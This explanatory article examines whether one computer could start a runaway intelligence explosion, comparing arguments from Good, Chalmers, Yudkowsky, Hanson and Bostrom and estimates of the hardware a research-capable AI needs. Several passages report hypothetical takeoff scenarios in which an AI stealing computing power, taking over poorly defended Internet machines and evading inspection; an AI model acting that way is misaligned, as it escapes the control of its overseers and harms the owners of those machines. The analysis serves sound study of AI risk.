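# Whether a single device could trigger a runaway intelligence explosion

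## What "one device" and "intelligence explosion" mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and many who took it up pictured a single machine. They imagined that someone would write a program good enough at programming to improve itself, that each improved version would be better at making the next improvement, and that the program would surpass human ability within days or months. People still disagree about whether one machine could start this process or whether it would take data centres, chip factories and a whole research economy.

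Whether one device is enough matters mostly for oversight. A government can find and inspect a large data centre, which needs a building, a heavy power supply and thousands of specialised chips. But ordinary computers are in homes and offices everywhere. If one of them could start an intelligence explosion, no one could watch every place where it might begin, and rules aimed at large sites would miss it. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, doubted that a ban would work even without this difficulty. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely lets somebody else get there first. His argument applies to machines of any size, but a small machine would also be easy to hide.

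"Device" here means one physical computer, with one or a few chips, that fits in a room and runs without a data centre.

### Good's definition

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long technical report by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the best-known passage in Good's paper.

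Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added the condition, which Vinge quotes, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

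Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine designs a better successor but the improvements shrink towards nothing, there is no intelligence explosion. Good also didn't need to require that the machine beat humans at everything. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that is very good at computer science might start the process while still being poor at other things, such as charming people.

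Good's earlier essay counts against reading him as an early supporter of the one-device view, even though the title, opening sentence and definition in his later paper all refer to a machine in the singular. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected the hardware to be expensive, because the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, and he suggested that a machine might improve itself "by becoming larger". He also expected such machines to communicate so closely that they would act as one, making it "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". If America and Russia each built one, he thought, the two would presumably decide to connect themselves, possibly by satellite, into a single machine that spanned two continents.

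### Runaway growth, a speed-up and steady progress

In a note to the 1962 essay, Good explained "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science. This describes only speed, and a process can be fast without being a runaway one.

Yudkowsky shows the difference with a deliberately naive calculation. If human researchers make steady progress, doubling the speed of computer chips every 18 months, twenty doublings take 30 years. If they get a tool that makes them work twice as fast but never gets better, the result is a one-off speed-up. The doubling time drops to 9 months and stays there, so twenty doublings take 15 years. If the researchers instead run on the chips, every doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of research. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and twenty fit into just under 36 months. On paper, the speed becomes infinite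 at month 36. Yudkowsky does not trust these figures, since physical limits would intervene, but they illustrate the pattern of a runaway process, in which each gain shortens the wait for the next.

By this standard, many dramatic changes are not intelligence explosions. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and the best-known critic of the one-machine scenario, modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. In his model, the world economy doubles within months. Yudkowsky classes this as a general economic speed-up because nothing in the model is smarter than a human or tries to invent something smarter.

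Yudkowsky calls the possible outcomes "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion". In a fizzle, each round of improvement returns less than the one before, and the process dies out. In combustion, AIs take over a growing share of the world's mental work and the whole economy gradually speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part. In an explosion, the first system to get lasting returns from improving itself quickly pulls ahead of the rest. Combustion and explosion differ both in how fast growth becomes and in whether one system is responsible for it. These differences need not occur together, since a whole economy of AIs might undergo runaway growth without any single system being responsible.

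### Five things a "single system" can be

Much of the confusion about the subject comes from the words "a single system", which people use for at least five different things:

- one chip or one computer, an object with a fixed amount of hardware;
- one running program, which may occupy part of a computer or be spread over thousands of them;
- one data centre, a building or campus full of linked computers;
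- one project, meaning a company, laboratory or state programme with its staff, its money and all its machines;
- the whole economy, with every laboratory, chip factory and customer in it.

Suppose a company's AI program runs on 20,000 chips in one data centre. The program writes a better method for training AI models, and the company's engineers test it in the company's second data centre. Whether the "system" improved itself without outside help depends on what the word refers to. The project as a whole did, because it includes the engineers and both data centres. The program and the first data centre did not, because they needed the engineers and the second data centre. None of the individual computers improved itself, and each did only a small part of the arithmetic. The claim is trivially true of the whole economy, because nothing outside the economy could have helped it. Anyone who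 hears that "an AI system improved itself" at this company and concludes that one computer could do so has confused the project with a computer.

The general case for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any particular choice from the list. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the possibility, say they do not assume early AIs will be "geographically local". Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. The one-device claim is therefore an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

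### Three readings of the claim

Most people picture Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he says he took from someone else. He and Hanson began arguing over it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In June 2011 they debated it before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street (*Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*). Yudkowsky described a small programming team that finds some deep new insights, combines them with published research, works in its basement for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

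On the strictest reading, the process stays on one device. The computer that runs the first self-improving program also runs every successor, up to human ability and past it. The hardware never changes, so all the gains must come from better software. An inspector would see only a computer that was switched on. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes writes that a similar scenario was a common idea a decade or two earlier, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little computing power. Yudkowsky describes something similar in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. He expects the critical event to be the first prototype that works, running on a two-gigahertz processor (the speed of an ordinary laptop) and doing small experiments on its own mental processes.

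Yudkowsky's fuller accounts, though, have the process start on one device and spread. In the debate, the AI absorbs much of the Internet, works out how proteins fold, and emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that sends back the finished proteins within seventy-two hours. In the 2013 report, it rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to "orders of magnitude more hardware on clustered servers". The device needs to do much less here than on the strict reading, because it has to run the program only until the program can earn, persuade or break its way onto other machines and use their computing power. The start would be just as hard to detect. The spread might leave traces, such as odd purchases or intrusions, though perhaps too late to be of use.

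Hanson's term "local explosion" is broader than "one device". It covers any single machine or project that goes in a short time from weak to stronger than the rest of the world. The explosion is local because the winner starts with a small share of the world, so a company with several data centres can qualify. In the debate, Hanson described the starting point as small "on even a town scale". He objected that such a project would have to outcompete everyone else's innovation combined, which applies whether it owns one computer or a hundred thousand. The motion was also about shares of the world. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had done.

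Yudkowsky often means this project-sized version too. In his "extremely local takeoff", a few leading projects keep most of their research secret. One of them finds a basic improvement in its algorithms, and its AI can expand onto more and more hardware while acting as a whole. At the opposite extreme, AIs trade their improvements freely and "no single part of that economy can go FOOM by itself" ("foom" is slang for the sudden takeoff).

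The amount of hardware that counts as "one device" varies even within the one debate. At some points Yudkowsky talks about a laptop; at another he asks what the right program could do on a "modern-day large computing cluster". This is less careless than it sounds, because he mainly wanted Hanson to say separately whether software could be vastly better than a human mind and whether one group would get it first. Neither answer settles how much hardware the software would need. A reader could agree with Yudkowsky on both points and still believe that the first such program will need a warehouse full of chips. Dismissing the laptop version as absurd also leaves his argument about one group getting there first unanswered.

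### The quantities used to compare machines

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine that does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is three orders of magnitude faster than one that does 10¹⁵. Memory is the amount of data a machine can keep ready for use, in bytes. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a chip can fetch from its memory each second.

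Nvidia's B200, a graphics chip built for AI work, does roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. It has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, reads from it at about 8 terabytes a second and draws about a kilowatt of power. A machine with a few of these chips still counts as a device. By comparison, xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with about 100,000 chips of Nvidia's previous generation, each about half as fast as a B200. Together they run at around 10²⁰ FLOP/s, some 50,000 times the speed of one B200, and newer sites are larger.

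Which end of that range matters depends on what the machine has to do. Today's leading AI models consist largely of internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training sets those numbers from data, and inference is running the finished model. Suppose a model has 100 billion internal numbers, each stored in one byte and all used in every step. It takes up 100 gigabytes, so it fits on one B200. To produce each new fragment of a word, the chip has to fetch all 100 gigabytes, which it can do about 80 times a second. Each fragment takes only about two operations per number, so the chip's arithmetic speed would allow about 10,000 fragments a second. Bandwidth therefore limits the speed of a single copy. Running many copies side by side uses the chip more efficiently, because one fetch can serve them all.

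Training the same model takes far more computation than running it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per internal number for every fragment of training text. With ten trillion fragments, that makes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full speed, the B200 would need about 95 years and Colossus in its original form about 17 hours, though real training runs reach perhaps half of full speed or less. So one chip can run this model comfortably but could not have trained it in any useful time. If every round of self-improvement meant training a successor from scratch with this much computation, a process confined to one device would stall in the first round. To get further, the program would have to find a way to make its successor with far less computation, or improve itself without full retraining.

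## The argument that one machine is enough

One chip would need about a century to train a large present-day model by the usual method. Anyone who thinks one device is enough therefore has to believe that a far cheaper way to make a capable AI exists, and that the device could find it. Writers have built up the case for this over some fifty years, often while arguing for something slightly different. In its strongest form the case has six premises:

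1. One device can run an AI that is able to do AI research.
2. Much better AI software is possible on that same hardware.
3. The AI can find this software by its own work.
4. Each gain brings on the next soon enough for the process to run away.
5. Meanwhile the machine needs nothing scarce from outside, such as new chips, fresh data or slow experiments.
6. The machine outruns everyone else who is working on AI.

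The first five premises together imply an intelligence explosion on one device. Premise 6 is needed only for the further claim that the machine would end up stronger than the rest of the world. If each of the first five has an 80% chance of being true, given that those before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

### From Good's leap to Chalmers's three steps

Good supplied premise 3 by counting machine design among the things an ultraintelligent machine would do better than people. He then concluded that an explosion would follow, which assumes premise 4, that the gains keep coming fast enough. He gave no reason to think that a small computer would be enough.

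In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split Good's leap into three steps. His equivalence premise is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. His extension premise is that an AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after. His amplification premise is that this will soon lead to an AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each holds only "absent defeaters", which are disasters, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for equivalence and decades for each of the other steps, so a reader can accept all three premises and still reject an explosion that takes weeks.

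Chalmers defends equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Both arguments support the claim that some computer could run human-level AI, but neither shows how large that computer would have to be, and premise 1 requires the AI to fit on one device.

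His case for extension comes closer to premise 2, that much better software is possible. It depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily improve it to yield geniuses. Emulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. If the AI is a program that learns, its makers can improve the learning method and extend the learning. But extending the learning takes more computation, which takes longer on one device.

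The amplification step comes from Good, and it rests on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, after 49 rounds the latest machine is over a hundred times as capable as the first. But if the gains halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first.

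Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He points out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This example is weak evidence because it compares two people at one moment, while the thesis is about what happens over many rounds as the easy improvements run out.

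Chalmers is more helpful on premise 3. He shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only some ability that helps to build systems with more of that same ability, such as programming, and a link between it and the abilities people care about. The machine could therefore start out good at only one kind of task. He offers less on premise 5. He counts shortages of energy and money among the defeaters, and remarks that most feedback loops in nature die down for lack of resources. The one-device case has to prove that no such shortage will hold the machine back, and Chalmers mostly sets the matter aside.

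### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, described in the first chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The company would use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the improvements to itself until it could dominate most industries. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI should do any better.

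Yudkowsky's answer is a seed AI, a program that improves its own methods of thinking. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't change the brains that did the inventing. With a seed AI, the inventor itself changes, and it uses each change to search for the next. In his blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff once the AI could rewrite a standard AI textbook as well as its own code, because until it understands the theory it can only tinker. He allowed that a slower cascade might begin earlier.

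By 2013 Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI might start out well below the level of a human computer scientist. Natural selection has no understanding, yet it produced humans after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs with far more insight. An AI might succeed with less insight than engineers and fewer trials than natural selection, and unlike natural selection it could use each improvement in its next search. He conceded that the evidence is also consistent with failure. A programmer can run an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) on its own code, but doing so repeatedly does not set off an explosion. An AI that makes up for weak insight by trying more designs also needs more computation, which is a particular problem for a single small machine because it has little to spare.

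Yudkowsky's example for premise 4 is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends as much on the length of each round as on the gain per round.

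He also arrives at premise 5 this way. An AI that can reinvest its gains, he argues, should prefer small, quick improvements to large, slow ones. Building a chip factory might multiply its capability by a hundred in a year, but changes to its code that gain only 0.1% an hour would compound to more than 6,000-fold over the same year. This comparison holds only if the hourly gains continue. Yudkowsky accepts that code changes eventually hit a ceiling, so his argument depends on that ceiling being high.

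He does not expect the AI to stay on its first machine, either. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make its self-improvement only ten times faster. That would still cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger stock of hardware. In this example the original cluster was not enough, though it was already bigger than most devices.

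### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, put the question of pace into one formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the intelligence of the system and dI/dt is how fast it rises. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Some of the effort may come from human researchers, but on a device that works alone, all of it comes from the system, so O grows as I grows.

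Suppose the machine starts at I = 1, its effort equals its intelligence, and time is measured in months. If recalcitrance stays at 10, the machine gains 0.1 a month at first and 1 a month by the time it reaches I = 10. It reaches 10 after 23 months and 100 after 46. If recalcitrance is instead always ten times I, it rises in proportion to effort, and the machine keeps gaining 0.1 a month. It then needs seven and a half years to reach 10 and more than 82 years to reach 100. An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart early on, because the first doubling takes about 7 months with constant recalcitrance and 10 months with rising recalcitrance.

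Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be lower for machines than for human brains because of the physical properties of computers. Benthall replies that recalcitrance may well rise, since a system that makes the easy improvements first is left with harder ones. Even constant recalcitrance gives only exponential growth, in which every doubling takes seven months. For the doublings to speed up, recalcitrance would have to fall as the machine improved. Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities, so nobody can look up the right value for recalcitrance.

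Benthall also tries to work out recalcitrance for one task, prediction. He argues that a machine that changes only its own software will eventually be limited by the speed of its hardware, and that it has to get better data from outside itself. Both limits constrain a single device more than a project that can buy chips and collect data.

### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are good comes from human ancestry. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanz brains, and humans can do vastly more. Natural selection produced this difference through random mutation and recombination, and he reads the fossil record as showing no sign that each further step took ten times as long as the one before. He admits this is hard to quantify. Still, if a blind process got steady returns from improving brains, a process that becomes better at improving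 itself ought to accelerate.

He also argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size alone made the difference, evolution from early hominids to humans would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the difference must lie in how the brain works, the biological counterpart of software. This favours premise 2, which Steven Byrnes revived in 2025 by claiming that a fairly simple core method of intelligence remains undiscovered.

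Yudkowsky also infers from the brain's energy use that greater intelligence does not require exponentially greater hardware. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk after such mutations to save energy. They grew instead, so better brain "software" must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

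Hominid evolution is better evidence for an AI that spreads to other machines than for one that stays on a single device. Software and hardware improved together in hominids, but the hardware of a fixed device can't improve. If better software makes extra hardware more valuable, the program gains more from other machines as its software improves.

The human case may also be atypical. The essay *The Curve of Capability* points out that from worms with hundreds of neurons up to vertebrates with billions, each increase in capability has required an exponential increase in brain size, and it treats humans as the one spectacular exception. An argument that extends the human pattern to machines needs some reason to expect that machines will resemble humans in this respect rather than other animals.

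The best-known reply, which Yudkowsky himself sets out at length, is that culture and population explain much of what humans have achieved. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and they can pass on what they learn. If writing and large populations partly explain how humans built nuclear weapons, the individual brain explains less of it. And if gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time step, nobody should expect the same enormous return from each later improvement in intelligence.

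Yudkowsky answers that the two causes work together. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be barely over the threshold for sharing knowledge, since AIs could copy complete skills to one another and people cannot. One reply is that the first small amount of shared knowledge may matter more than all later improvements in sharing it. Yudkowsky counters with the printing press, which came long after people began to accumulate knowledge but seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing.

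The point about population weakens the one-device claim more than it weakens the general case for an intelligence explosion, because a large data centre could run a population of AIs, while one device could run only a single system or a modest number of copies. The device would have one advantage over early humans, because it could start with much of what people have already written down. But everyone else in AI research also has this material and has already used it to find the easier improvements.

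### Loosemore and Goertzel's bottlenecks

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel address a list of possible bottlenecks drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg. They assume that someone has already built an AI as good as a human AI researcher, so they take premise 1 for granted except for the question of size. They define an explosion as a rise to roughly 100 or 1,000 times human level, even if it takes a century.

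Their answers, in brief, are these:

- Economic growth and investment: a working human-level AI would attract money at once, and governments would race to build their own.
- Experiments: companies complain that researchers are scarce, and seldom that nature is too slow, so the limit on the speed of experiments probably lies some way off.
- Software complexity: an AI that could not improve its software could move to faster hardware instead.
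- Hardware: if the first AI needs a supercomputer, its owners can make few copies and the explosion starts slowly. If it needs much less, it starts at full speed.
- Bandwidth: AIs can divide research into separate parts and so need little communication. Inside one AI, speed could rise a long way before internal bandwidth became a limit, because neurons signal so slowly.
- Delays from the speed of light: these matter when parts of a machine are far apart, and they should not prevent the first thousandfold speed-up.

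They add to Sandberg's list the idea that human-level intelligence might need a quantum computer. They see no evidence for this and think such a requirement would only cause a delay while engineers developed the hardware.

Some of these answers apply well to a single device. A small machine has short wires, so the speed of light limits it less than it limits a data centre. The answers on hardware and software don't apply, because copying the AI many times takes many machines, and moving to faster hardware means leaving the device. Being unable to make these copies is a serious loss, since Loosemore and Goertzel call the copying of skilled AIs one of the most significant mechanisms at the core of an intelligence explosion.

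Greater speed may not make up for a lack of ability. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks (cited in Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review*). This objection is stronger against a seed AI that starts below human level than against an AI that can already do research, because a researcher who works a thousand times faster gets more done.

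Loosemore and Goertzel doubt that a lone inventor would build the first such AI. They expect teams working on similar projects to keep pace with any single inventor, and they doubt that a team could keep such a long and difficult project secret.

### Which premises each reading needs

How much each premise matters depends on whether the process stays on one device, starts on one device and spreads, or belongs to a project with many machines.

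| Premise | Stays on one device | Starts on one device and spreads | Belongs to one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One device runs a research-capable AI | Needed, for every successor too | Needed, or at least an AI that can get hold of other machines | Not needed |
| 2. Much better software for the same hardware | Needed for the entire rise | Needed only until the AI reaches other machines | Useful, but more hardware can make up for it |
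| 3. The AI finds the software by its own work | Needed throughout | Needed at the start | Partly needed, since staff can help |
| 4. Gains come fast enough to run away | Needed on fixed hardware | Needed, with growing hardware | Needed, with large and perhaps growing hardware |
| 5. Nothing scarce from outside | Needed throughout | Needed until the AI spreads, after which it must find computers to rent or steal | Needed only for things the project lacks |
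| 6. The machine outruns everyone else | Needed for the stronger conclusion | Needed for the stronger conclusion | Needed for a local explosion in Hanson's sense |

A process that stays on one device demands the most from software, because every gain has to come from it. Evidence for the project version therefore only partly supports the single-device version. Forethought's recent report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI progress could accelerate through software alone, on a constant amount of hardware. This scenario combines premises 2 and 4 and removes the wait for new chip factories. But a constant amount of hardware can still mean several data centres, so acceleration under those conditions would not show that one device is enough. If progress could not accelerate even with that much hardware, that would be strong evidence against the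 single-device version, which also has fixed hardware but far less of it.

Premise 6 adds a comparison with other people's progress. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that self-improvement produces a single winner only if it is the fastest way to make progress. A device could double its capability every seven months and still fall behind a company that doubled its own every six months by buying chips and hiring researchers.

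## How much hardware a research-capable AI needs

Premise 1 is that one device can run an AI able to do AI research. People do AI research with their brains, so the usual way to estimate the hardware needed is to ask how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. The answers differ by many orders of magnitude, and a gaming PC is fast enough to meet the low estimates.

### Counting the brain's operations

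The best-known estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith tries four methods. He gives most weight to one that counts the signals between brain cells. Neurons send each other spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, across connections called synapses. The calculation has three factors:

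- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each neuron spikes about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- A computer needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP to work out what each arriving spike does to the next neuron.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that this range also covers learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, since most are slower, rarer or less precise. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. A single B200 does about 2 × 10¹⁵, so on his best guess one chip can already do enough arithmetic. At 10¹⁷, the top of his range, it would take about 50 chips.

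The estimate could be too high or too low. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. A higher figure is also possible, because some researchers model a single neuron with a whole artificial neural network, which could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain.

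Carlsmith's attempts to check the figure against the retina show how imprecise the evidence is. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina's work at 10⁹ calculations a second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Estimates based on newer neural networks that predict the retina's output scale up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his range is too low. He also admits that his method of finding experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers.

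In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for the low end, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes prefers an estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because 10¹⁵ seems to come from an unexplained figure in a talk and a calculation that rounded several values up. He also thinks 1 FLOP per spike is enough.

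Byrnes would then divide the estimate by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. For comparison, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes orders of magnitude longer. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful imitation of it on a 3-gigahertz PC, though rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. These examples make a large reduction plausible, but they don't establish the factor of 100, for which Byrnes says he has no justification. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

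Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. By his figures, that card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better.

These probabilities apply to the AI about three years after the method becomes widely known, when programmers have had time to make it efficient. A one-device explosion depends on the first version, which could need far more hardware. Byrnes replies that researchers try many more ideas on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or university group might find the method and fit it to whatever machines it owns. That is possible, but a university group can own hundreds of chips, so a discovery there would not show that one device is enough.

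When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AI, five years after its first demonstration. This is about 3,000 times his figure, even though the Metaculus test requires less ability than von Neumann's. He suspects that the forecasters assume no important new algorithms. If so, he and they disagree mostly about software. He doubts his own figure mainly for a similar reason, that researchers might miss a principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power.

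An AI that does research might also need less computation than a human brain. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that a program can beat people at chess with much less computation than an insect brain uses. Before such programs existed, chess seemed to demand all of human intelligence. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science, would do science better than people. Evolution had little chance to adapt the human brain to programming, so an AI designed for research could probably manage with less computation, though nobody knows how much less.

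### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith warns that FLOP/s alone don't determine whether a computer is good enough, because memory and bandwidth also matter. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

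Byrnes thinks an AI could run with about 10 gigabytes of memory. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of information a language model stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times as much of this information as any person. A person would then hold 1 gigabyte of it, and the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes in total. The RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes about a hundred times a second.

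In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes had also confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of tentative ideas, nearly all false, in case evidence builds up for one. He left his 75% unchanged, saying he had allowed for errors of this size.

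The correction is a bigger problem for a gaming PC than Byrnes suggests. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the 100 gigabytes would have to sit in the PC's main memory, behind a link that carries roughly 32 gigabytes a second. One pass through everything would take about three seconds. Byrnes's partial answer is that people don't search their whole memory for each thought. They often need a hint to recall something they know, so most of their knowledge must be inactive at any moment. An AI that worked the same way could leave most of its knowledge in slow memory. A B200 avoids the problem because all 100 gigabytes fit in its own fast memory.

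Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and AI hardware, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, because of memory rather than speed. As Byrnes understands him, storing the brain's knowledge in less memory requires more arithmetic. A commenter under Byrnes's post adds that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when they can reuse each number many times, but a single brain-like network would need about one byte from memory for every operation. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the network would need about 100 RTX 4090s to fetch the data.

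Byrnes replies by citing GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. One pass forward and back takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of the cortex would use about ten times as much in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time needed to think a thought. If Cannell were right, a compact system should need more arithmetic than the brain, but GPT-3 appears to need less. However, one pass produces only a fragment of a word, so comparing it to a thought makes GPT-3 look more efficient than it is. Byrnes's answer also does little to address the commenter's point about bandwidth.

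If Byrnes is wrong and an AI needs one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would need 100 terabytes of memory, which would take more than 500 B200s. No single device, as this report defines it, would have enough memory, however fast its chip. Byrnes lists this among the more likely ways his conclusion could be wrong.

### A home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky has made a far stronger claim. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if people got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995 after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work.

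Byrnes could find no written justification for either claim. He repeats one objection to the 286, that it is too slow to handle live video, which takes a few operations on every pixel of every frame. This isn't decisive here, since an AI that does research on AI could work entirely with text and code. Byrnes's own objection, which is harder to avoid, is about memory. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and he doubts that this is enough to hold the necessary knowledge of the world. The chip is also too slow to work out afresh whatever it can't store. The memory objection also applies to a typical home computer in 1995, which was much faster but had no more than 16 megabytes.

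Yudkowsky's claim is about the end point of centuries of progress, so even if he is right, we can infer little from it about the first AI that can do research. It would matter for the later rounds of an explosion, because it implies that the software on a modern device could be enormously improved.

### Training from scratch

The estimates so far are for running a finished AI. The table shows how long various amounts of training would take on a device that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in practice, about a fifth of a B200's full speed. The figures for OpenAI's later models come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the one for GPT-5 is speculative.

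| What the device trains | Computation | Time at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A brain-like learner, for 20 years of experience at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 5 years |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 24 years |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025), a model that anyone can download | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 years |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,200 years |

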